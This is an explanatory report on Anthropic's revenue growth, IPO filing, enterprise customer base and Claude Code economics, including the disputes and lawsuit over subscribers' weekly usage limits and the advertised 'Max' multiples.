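# Anthropic's revenue growth, enterprise business and Claude Code

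## How fast has Anthropic's revenue grown, and what do the figures measure?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Former OpenAI researchers led by siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president, founded it in 2021 to focus on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with a stated public benefit. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, Anthropic defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

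Anthropic sells Claude in three ways. Developers and companies can connect their own software to the models through an interface called the API and pay by the token, a small unit of text, for both input and output. Individuals and organizations can subscribe to Claude's apps. Customers can also buy access through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which the research firm Sacra lists alongside the API. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these cloud marketplaces (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Usage charges, as opposed to flat fees, made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), and many customers have made no long-term commitment, so sales can change substantially within weeks.

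### Run-rate revenue and recognized revenue

Until the prospectus appeared, outsiders followed Anthropic's sales mostly through its run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, which projects recent revenue over a year. Anthropic multiplies its usage charges from the latest 28 days by 13 (13 such periods make 364 days), then adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, repeated this formula in May from a Reuters Breakingviews column that cited an unnamed source. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the same formula in an account of the amended prospectus. A company with $100 million of usage charges in 28 days and $20 million of monthly subscriptions would have a run rate of $1.54 billion, even if its revenue had been far lower in every actual year.

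Recognized revenue is the amount a company earned in a past period under accounting rules. Anthropic cautions in the filing that the run rate is neither a substitute for recognized revenue nor a forecast. It adds that the run rate can swing with holidays and may include money from customers it later finds breaking its usage policies. Nolan put those customers' share at 5% to 7% of revenue in 2026. Martin Peers, in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, had complained in the spring that annualized figures were "not exactly what investors need to know".

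These figures are still the only continuous record of the growth. The January 2025 figure below comes from flyingpenguin's *Where’s Ed*, a blog post that reproduces a list by the critic Ed Zitron. The figures for the middle of that year come from two press reports, *Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualised revenue on business demand for AI* and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's own announcements from the end of 2025 to May 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) adds a figure for March. The July figure is less certain because it comes from an unnamed person in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Ehsan took the October figure from the amended prospectus and calculated the September one.

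| Date | Run-rate revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $1 billion | flyingpenguin |
| Mid-2025 | $3 billion | *Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualised revenue on business demand for AI* |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | The Next Web |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Willison |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | Willison |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion | Axios |
| April 6, 2026 | over $30 billion | Willison |
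| May 2026 | over $47 billion | Willison |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | Reuters |
| September 30, 2026 | about $71 billion | Ehsan |
| October 31, 2026 | about $81 billion | Ehsan |

When Anthropic reached the $3 billion mark, Alex Clayton of the venture firm Meritech said that the firm had studied more than 200 software companies that went public and none had grown this fast. Snowflake, a fast-growing data company, took six quarters to go from $1 billion to $2 billion.

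Recognized revenue for a year is smaller than the year-end run rate because it includes the earlier, lower months. Anthropic recognized revenue of $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times that of 2024, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, which cites a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus. That total was about half of December's $9 billion run rate.

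The quarterly figures below come from Ehsan and, for early 2026, from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The growth rates for 2026 come from a CNBC report that Tsai quotes in *Anthropic S-1* (2026). The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus the first nine months.

| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
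|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | about 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

The run rates are consistent with the quarterly revenue figures. May's run rate of $47 billion means about $3.9 billion a month, and second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion averages just under $3.9 billion a month. The two should be close because May was the middle month of a quarter in which revenue was rising. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, which falls between the run rates for the end of July and the end of September.

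One accounting choice makes both series larger than they might otherwise be. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud marketplace, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and books the cloud company's share as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI counts only its own portion of certain partner sales. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on which party controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, and that two companies with the same business can reasonably reach different conclusions. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that reporting revenue net of the cloud companies' share would lower it by about 6% to 10%. For the third quarter, that would be a reduction of $1.0 billion to $1.7 billion, which is large enough to matter in a comparison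 with OpenAI but far too small to explain the growth.

### What the doubters said, and what the prospectus settled

Ed Zitron challenged the figures in May 2026 in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*. On March 9, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, had said under oath in a court filing that the company's revenue was "exceeding $5 billion to date". Yet the run rates announced between January 2025 and early March 2026 implied about $6.66 billion for those months alone. Zitron also thought the leaked first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion was incompatible with Rao's statement, since it would mean that Anthropic had earned over 90% of its lifetime revenue in three months. He suspected that Anthropic was counting customers' prepayments as revenue before delivering the service.

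Willison answered that Anthropic had published its run rates while announcing investments, and that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. A lie was even less likely because the true numbers would come out once the company filed to go public.

The figures did come out, and they support Willison on revenue. Anthropic earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and a twelfth of that in 2024, which brought its lifetime revenue to about $5 billion at the end of 2025. Rao's figure matches that total and probably covered revenue only through the end of that year, though this is an inference. By March 9 the total must have been nearer $7 billion. Zitron's sum of the run rates was therefore about right, and the sworn statement was low but still true, because it said "exceeding". The prepayment theory is also much weaker now, because under standard accounting a company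 recognizes prepaid money as revenue only as it delivers the service.

Zitron's argument about profit was stronger. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Anthropic expected its first operating profit, $559 million, in the second quarter. Zitron doubted that the profit would last, pointing out that SpaceX was to charge Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for computing power but had agreed to a lower fee in May and June. Anthropic's actual profit for the quarter was larger, at $974 million, but it made no operating profit in the next quarter.

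### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue growth from one quarter to the next fell from 144% to 47% in the summer of 2026. The increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion. The 47% rate is almost exactly that of late 2025, so the two quarters in between look like the unusual ones, but by then investors were valuing the company based on those two quarters.

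Monthly figures make the summer look weaker still. The financial writer Henry Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, calculated them on October 15 from an early report of $16.8 billion in revenue for the quarter. July's run rate of $65 billion implies revenue of about $5.4 billion that month. That leaves $11.4 billion for August and September together, or $5.7 billion each, so sales had barely grown since July. Blodget also thought it was a bad sign that Anthropic had given investors no run rate for September. Ehsan's later figure of $71 billion is consistent with this reading, since it implies growth of about 4% to 5% a month.

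Blodget offered several possible explanations. August is a slow month for business software, and Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Customers may also have started to spend less freely and move some work to cheaper Chinese models, which would be more worrying than a capacity shortage. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put more weight on the products, saying that users had disliked several of the Claude Opus releases and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

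Price cuts also played a small part. Anthropic attributes a decrease of about $600 million between the two quarters to lower prices on new model versions and to contractual discounts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without that decrease, revenue would have grown by about 52%, still far below 144%.

October's figures supported Mowshowitz's view. The run rate rose by $10 billion, or 14%, that month, roughly the monthly pace between May and July. Such a rebound is hard to reconcile with a lasting fall in demand, but it fits easily with a slow August or a shortage of capacity. However, this is only one month, and the formula multiplies a 28-day window by 13, so a good October raises the run rate a lot. Anthropic warns in the amended filing that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

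### Losses, profits and cash

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and positive operating cash flow of $3.9 billion. These figures are all correct but measure different things.

Most of the net loss comes from the rise in Anthropic's own valuation. The company had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As its valuation climbed, reaching $965 billion in a spring funding round, the shares it owed to noteholders became more valuable. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, even though the company pays out no cash. Changes in the value of these notes and similar instruments came to $72.4 billion, and Franzen found another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments in the cash-flow statement.

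The operating loss excludes all this and measures only how far the cost of running the business exceeded revenue. Operating expenses were about $17 billion, including $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for staff, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. By Dina's account, the operating loss in 2025 was $8.06 billion, or about $1.75 for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it was about four cents for every dollar.

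Some operating expenses do not use up cash either. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, was $1.62 billion for the half-year. Anthropic attributes the better cash flow partly to when customers paid and when it paid suppliers, so part of the remaining gap to $3.9 billion may not recur. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it.

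In the third quarter the operating result turned negative again, with a loss of $567 million, as operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Anthropic mainly blames computing power bought under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put the cost of this computing power at $5 billion. Anthropic also cites a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity, without which the quarter would have ended with an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term contracts are a better indication of how the business is doing than the donation charge. Adjusted operating income rose slightly to $2.46 billion but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue, because each dollar of sales had become more expensive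 to serve. Anthropic expects cheaper long-term capacity to replace the short-term contracts, but this requires spending commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The share sale

The third-quarter results did not deter investors. Early in November Anthropic had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, almost all of them new shares whose proceeds go to the company. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

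Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That valuation was about 25 times the October run rate, the latest revenue figure Anthropic has published. The shares closed at just over $97, still 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

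## Who pays Anthropic, and how much of the growth comes from Claude Code?

Anthropic sells mainly to other companies, while OpenAI started with a consumer app, ChatGPT. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users but only 50 million consumer subscribers, or 5.6%, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

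### Why Anthropic concentrated on businesses and developers

In its prospectus, Anthropic argues that developers often bring new technology into an organization because they understand how systems work and colleagues trust their judgment of technical tools. A programmer starts using Claude alone, then persuades the team, and eventually the employer signs a contract. Anthropic says that most of its growth so far came this way and that it has needed a smaller team than other large enterprise technology companies. It also says that it organizes its research priorities, product plans and marketing around business use. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 drew a blunter conclusion in the headline of *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, which says that Anthropic does not care about ordinary users.

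Anthropic has no plan to sell advertising, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), so free users bring in money only if they later subscribe or persuade an employer to buy. Anthropic counts the cost of their computing power as a sales and marketing expense.

Anthropic wrote this account for investors after the strategy had worked, and it may make the choice look more deliberate than it was. Anthropic also acknowledges that if a rival with a stronger consumer app wins over individual users, it will lose the people who would have introduced Claude at work.

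### The customers

Usage charges brought in $13.06 billion, or 80% of first-half revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $3.22 billion. Subscriptions include the Team and Enterprise plans that organizations buy, as 华尔街见闻 points out, so individuals' Pro and Max plans account for less than 20% of revenue. Anthropic does not disclose how much less. The split between usage charges and subscriptions is nonetheless often treated as one between businesses and individuals. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), for example, attributes the 80% to enterprise customers.

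Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the number of customers worth more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 a year later. There were about 20 at the end of 2023. Franzen reports that more than 1,900 of the current customers each brought in at least $1 million over the previous 12 months, including about 250 that brought in at least $10 million.

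Most of the growth seems to come from existing customers. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, according to Rijo, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. Total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times that of a year earlier, so existing customers probably account for roughly 70% of the increase. This estimate is rough because Anthropic leaves Pro and Max subscribers out of the retention figure.

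Anthropic's top five customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan. That comes to about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. No single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue.

Anthropic also depends heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to sell Claude. The share of its revenue that came through their cloud marketplaces rose from about 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. All three compete with Anthropic for users. They have a reason to keep selling Claude because they take a share of each sale, but they could also steer customers toward their own models.

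### How a coding agent works, and why it uses so many tokens

Existing customers could increase their spending ninefold partly because they began to use Claude differently. A chatbot answers a question once. Claude Code is a coding agent, which Anthropic describes as "planning, writing, testing, and debugging" software, in a passage quoted by Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Suppose a developer asks it to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice:

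1. The program sends Claude the request, along with instructions and a list of the actions available, such as reading a file or running a command.
2. Claude asks to search the project for the payment code. The program runs the search and sends back the results.
3. Claude reads the relevant files and writes a correction, which the program saves.
4. Claude asks to run the shop's tests. One fails, and the program sends back the error message.
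5. Claude revises the correction and runs the tests again, repeating this until they pass.

The model keeps no memory between these steps, so the program has to resend the earlier files and messages each time. In *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, Rojas (2026) says the bills mount up because the model rereads this material.

In an invented but realistic example, a session opens with 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. The model would read about 1.17 million tokens in total over a 30-step task, while a short chat question and its answer might come to 1,000. A 60-step task would require about 4.1 million, three and a half times as many, because the model rereads a longer history at each later step. The bill rises less steeply, since Anthropic charges a lower rate for text the model has recently processed, but an agent still costs far more than a chat.

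Anthropic can earn more from each user as its agent becomes more capable, because people trust it with longer tasks. Anthropic's public estimate of what Claude Code costs large companies rose from about $6 to about $13 a day per programmer within months, according to Rojas. Over 21 working days, $13 a day comes to about $270 a month, more than 13 times the price of a Pro subscription.

The heaviest users spend much more than that. In the third quarter of 2026, people on the Claude Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, according to prospectus figures reported by 华尔街见闻. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. The 20-fold difference is often described as applying to all of companies' Claude Code users, even in the summary above the 华尔街见闻 article.

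The figure of 20 is accurate, but it compares the heaviest coders with the average non-coder. Rojas' estimate suggests a typical programmer spends about four times as much as a non-coder. Even so, five of the heaviest coders bring in about as much revenue as 100 colleagues who never use Claude Code.

### Did coding drive the growth?

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. Claude Code's run-rate revenue reached $1 billion by November and passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. By then, business subscriptions to it had quadrupled since the start of January, and businesses accounted for more than half of its revenue.

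An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code "the biggest catalyst" of Anthropic's growth. Willison similarly argued that, for both leading companies, agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were the products customers would pay serious money for, whereas ChatGPT had earned comparatively little despite its enormous popularity.

Claude Code's direct contribution was smaller than these descriptions suggest. Its $2.5 billion was about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion run rate in February 2026. The company's run rate had risen by about $13 billion since January 2025, before Claude Code existed, so the product accounted for about 19% of the increase, a large share for a one-year-old product.

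Some of that remainder also came from coding. The coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot buy access to Claude through the API, and their payments do not count as Claude Code revenue. No customer brought in more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the two together cannot have brought in more than 20%. If Claude Code kept its February share, all three would make up at most 38%. But other companies also use the API to build coding tools, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much they spend on it. The prospectus divides revenue only into usage charges and subscriptions, with no figure for coding.

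The last published figure for Claude Code is also from February, and Anthropic has added most of its revenue since then. Its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, more than 80% of which it added after that figure was published. Coding's share may have risen since February as agents took on longer tasks, or fallen as other office workers adopted Claude.

Some evidence suggests that other office workers are adopting Claude. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office work outside programming, as a preview in January 2026, and it says adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". That comparison doesn't measure revenue, however, and the average of under $75 a month suggests that most non-coders still use Claude lightly. Coding is therefore probably the largest single source of the growth, but it is unproven that coding supplies most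 of Anthropic's revenue.

### How secure the revenue is

The ninefold increase in spending by existing customers could reverse quickly, since Kahn reports that many can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. Even if no customer left, spending could fall if finance departments told their programmers to run fewer agents or use a cheaper model.

Some finance departments had reason to do so by the middle of 2026. An AI consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating" and that some open models were just as good. These are anecdotes, and Anthropic was still gaining customers that spring.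 In April it overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software.

Later data from Ramp strengthens the worry. Its index covers transactions at more than 85,000 US businesses, and spending by the top 1% of AI buyers peaked in July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Anthropic's growth slowed at the same time. The timing suggests that weaker demand from the biggest spenders contributed to the summer slowdown, but the index covers spending on all AI suppliers and cannot rule out a shortage of computing capacity at Anthropic.

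OpenAI is the most direct competitor, because its Codex does the same job as Claude Code. Anthropic refuses further discounts to business customers who have used up the tokens they bought, which has given OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. Customers also move quickly to the newest model. Azhar's *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026) found that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This helps Anthropic when its new model is better than its rivals', but a disappointing release can hurt sales within months, which fits Mowshowitz's explanation of the third quarter.

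In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new top models at higher API prices, and both began charging business customers those prices instead of offering what Willison calls "the previous extreme discounts". By the third quarter, Anthropic was partly reversing these increases with the price cuts and discounts that cost it about $600 million in revenue. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the cause.

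Better models can also reduce what Anthropic earns from each task. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who switches must then run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before. Customers may well do so, since cheaper agents are worth using on more problems, but Anthropic depends on that extra use to keep growing.

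To make its income more predictable, Anthropic has been moving business customers to multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel. Customers commit to a minimum spend in exchange for a lower price per token. These contracts still cover only a small part of the business. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, according to Kahn, which is less than it took in during the second quarter alone.

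## Why did Anthropic limit its Claude Code subscribers, and why did they object?

Individual subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so each extra token their coding agents use adds to Anthropic's costs but not its revenue. Since 2025, Anthropic has tried to contain those costs by limiting use.

Anthropic introduced its most expensive individual plans, called Max, on April 9, 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription* (2025) reported that a $100 version would allow five times as many queries as the existing Pro plan, and a $200 version 20 times as much usage. Anthropic named them Max 5x and Max 20x. By late July 2025, all three paid plans included Claude Code, but free accounts did not.

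### Why heavy users are a problem on a flat fee

In a post on July 28, 2025, Anthropic gave the extreme example of a user who "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even $20,000 equals 100 months of subscription fees. Anthropic did not specify the period, or whether it valued the usage at API prices or at its own cost. If it used API prices and its own cost was a tenth of those, $20,000 of usage would still have cost it $2,000.

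A few such people can make a plan unprofitable. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $200 each, or $20,000. If 95 of them cost $100 each to serve and the other five cost $3,000 each, Anthropic spends $24,500 and loses money. A cap that holds those five to $1,000 each reduces the cost to $14,500 without affecting the other 95. These numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic would set a limit that it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

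Heavy use also costs more when computing power is scarce, because Anthropic could have sold the same capacity through the API.

### The cut-offs of July 2025 and the weekly limits

On Monday, July 14, 2025, heavy users of Claude Code, many of them paying $200 a month, began to reach their usage limits much sooner than before. *Anthropic tightens usage limits for Claude Code* (Brandom, 2025) reports that they saw only the message "Claude usage limit reached" and a time when they could resume. Anthropic had not announced a change, and it told TechCrunch only that it was working on slow response times, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic appears to tighten the usage limits for Claude code*. SiliconANGLE's *Claude users experienced unannounced usage limit reductions* (2025) reports more than half a dozen service disruptions that week, so a shortage of capacity is the most likely cause.

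Two weeks later Anthropic announced two weekly limits for subscribers, to start on August 28. One covered all models and the other covered only Opus 4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*. These were in addition to an existing limit that reset every five hours. Anyone who reached a weekly limit could buy more usage at API prices.

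Anthropic blamed subscribers who ran Claude Code around the clock. It also blamed those who shared accounts or resold access, which it told VentureBeat "affects performance for everyone". Many developers objected that Anthropic was punishing them for what a few people did, though some accepted that it had little choice. The estimate that 5% of subscribers would reach a limit was based on usage in July 2025, so it is a poor guide to how many do now that agents take on longer tasks.

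Anthropic also emailed subscribers on each plan an estimate of how much they could use. *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), the complaint in a later lawsuit, quotes the emails:

| Plan | Monthly price | Sonnet 4, hours per week | Opus 4, hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 40–80 | not stated |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 15–35 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 24–40 |

The estimate of 240 hours presumably adds up the hours of several agents working at once, since a week has only 168 hours. Anthropic warned that the real figure would vary with the size of a project and the user's settings.

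### What "20x" multiplied

The Max 20x plan offered six times as much Sonnet 4 per week as Pro (240 ÷ 40, or 480 ÷ 80), and Max 5x offered 3.5 times as much as Pro. Max 20x, at $200, cost twice as much as Max 5x and gave about 1.7 times the Sonnet hours and 1.1 to 1.6 times the Opus hours.

Anthropic's checkout page nevertheless advertised a 50% saving on Max 20x. That would be correct if the two Max plans provided five and twenty times Pro's usage, as their names suggest, because $100 for five Pro allowances is $20 each and $200 for twenty is $10 each. By the hours given in the emails, however, the same amount of Sonnet 4 use cost $20 on Pro, about $29 on Max 5x and about $33 on Max 20x.

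Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025) noted the factor of six within days. Following TechCrunch, it suggested that "20x" might still hold for tokens or computing power, but Anthropic had not clarified this. In court a year later, Anthropic explained that the multiples applied to each five-hour session.

A Max 20x subscriber could therefore do 20 times as much as a Pro subscriber in a session but only six times as much in a week. If both used every session fully, the Max subscriber would reach the weekly limit in 30% as many sessions. Karl Kahn, who brought the lawsuit, found in 2026 that one full session used 15% of his weekly allowance, so he could use fewer than seven full sessions a week. The smaller increase in the weekly limit explains why some people complained that they reached it sooner after upgrading.

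The distinction hardly mattered when the Max plans were new, because there was no weekly cap. It mattered from August 2025, but in November Anthropic still promised "20 times more usage than the Pro plan" on its help page *How much does the Max plan cost?*, with no mention of sessions.

### Repricing other companies' tools

Claude Code is one of many programs that can run Claude as an agent. Some subscribers used their plans with outside programs, notably the open-source agent OpenClaw, until Anthropic stopped covering that use on April 4, 2026. In an email quoted in InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026), Anthropic told subscribers that such tools would "draw from extra usage instead of from your subscription".

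Subscribers could still connect tools such as OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for what the tools used, and Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to The Decoder. The Next Web (2026) reported that costs rose by as much as 50 times for some users. An increase of that size would take someone on a $20 plan to $1,000 a month. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February and so was not a neutral critic, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Subscribers also questioned the cost and Anthropic's reasons. Besides saving capacity, Anthropic may have had a commercial motive, since the plans still included its own Claude Code.

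In May Anthropic partly reversed the decision. Paid plans would again cover outside tools, but only up to a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The credit limits how much Anthropic can lose on each subscriber's use of outside tools. Many subscribers saw it as another restriction. When a Claude Code product manager explained the rules in a thread, it filled with critical replies, some accusing Anthropic of "gaslighting".

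### The increase that was also a cut

Anthropic was loosening its other limits at the same time. On May 6 it announced a deal to use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's data center in Memphis, and Dario Amodei told a developer conference that the purpose was to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits that day and stopped lowering them at peak hours, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic relaxed these limits as soon as it had secured more computing power, which is good evidence that scarce computing power was a real reason for them. However, a larger five-hour limit doesn't help subscribers who have already reached their weekly limit.

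A week later, on May 13, Anthropic raised the weekly limits by 50% for Claude Code subscribers on the Pro, Max and Team plans and on some older Enterprise plans, according to its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). The increase was temporary, but Anthropic extended it three times, moving the end date from July 13 to July 19, then to August 31 and finally to September 13.

On August 29 Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise the standard weekly limits by 25% from September 14. Since May, however, subscribers had had limits 50% above the standard, so the change reduced their limits by about 17% (from 150 to 125, if the standard was 100). Because the monthly fee stayed the same, the price per unit of allowed use rose by 20%.

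Commenters on the forum Hacker News called the announcement "doublespeak" and a lie. Some reports claimed that Anthropic had admitted the cut only after deleting its first post. In *The Raise That Is a Cut*, the programmer who blogs as paddo (2026) found that the original post was still online, with the 17% figure in the next post of the same thread. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the cut, though it put the more flattering number first. In paddo's view, Anthropic's real mistake was extending a temporary offer for four months, by which time subscribers regarded 150 as normal.

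paddo also argues that on a flat-fee plan the limit is effectively the price, because Anthropic can change what a subscriber gets without changing the $200. One Hacker News user reported paying $800 a month for several Max 20x accounts and using an estimated $12,000 of tokens at API prices. That is a single person's estimate, but it suggests how large the discount can be for someone who uses a plan fully.

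If the limit determines what subscribers get for their money, they have reason to want it in units they can check. Claude's settings page shows what percentage of the weekly limit a subscriber has used, but not how many tokens that represents. Anthropic last gave estimates in hours in 2025, for models it has since replaced, so nobody outside the company can say what the new 125 amounts to. In *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, a Hacker News discussion from July 2025, one user objected that people can't ration their usage without being able to measure it.

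Anthropic renamed the plans on October 30. Max 5x became Max and Max 20x became Ultra, with prices and weekly allowances unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Anthropic removes the five-hour limit for Ultra subscribers once it has verified their accounts to guard against fraud and abuse. Its help pages now list weekly allowances of five times Pro's for Max and ten times Pro's for Ultra, according to 林's *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (2026).

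The plan that Anthropic had sold as "20x" thus gives ten times Pro's weekly usage. This is more than the factor of six in the 2025 emails, so Anthropic either raised the allowance in between or estimated it poorly at first. A Pro allowance now costs $20 on all three plans, so the largest plan no longer offers its advertised discount.

### The lawsuit over "5x or 20x more usage"

Kahn sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco on June 14, 2026. He had upgraded from Pro to Max 5x in January and to Max 20x in April, and says he relied on the advertised multiples and the 50% saving. He wants to represent everyone in the United States who bought a Max plan for themselves on Anthropic's website or desktop app since April 9, 2025. A second subscriber, Solomon Smith, later joined the case.

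The complaint contends that subscribers could not check the multiples because each received only the email about their own plan. But Neowin had published all three sets of hours in 2025, which weakens this argument. The complaint's stronger argument is that buyers would not have seen any of those hours on the checkout pages.

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that customers should have understood that the extra usage applied to each session, and it pointed to a help page. On November 6, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed. In the *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, Tse called the advertising "plausibly misleading" because customers who pay by the month could reasonably expect 20 times the usage per month. The explanation about sessions was two links away from the main sales pages.

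Judge Tse let the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract proceed, along with Smith's claim under a state consumer law, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under that law because Kahn had not shown in enough detail that his use was personal rather than commercial. The judge also dismissed claims under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws, and a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits partway through billing periods. The plaintiffs may amend and refile the dismissed claims.

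At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the order does not find that Anthropic misled anyone. Even if the plaintiffs win on the surviving claims, the result would mostly restrict how Anthropic advertises its limits. The objection that Anthropic changes plans after people have paid for them has so far failed in court.

### Did subscribers leave?

The evidence for cancellations is anecdotal. Axios reported that some of the people who replied angrily to the May rules claimed to be switching to OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI encouraged switching by offering new business customers two free months. Nobody has published a count of those who left. paddo believes that an earlier dispute, over extra charges for the Fable 5 model in July, mostly led professionals to take out several AI subscriptions at once rather than cancel. If so, frustrated subscribers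 may keep paying Anthropic but give more of their work to a competitor.

Anthropic's published figures cannot settle the question, because its retention rate excludes these subscribers and growth in business use could mask even a large number of cancellations.

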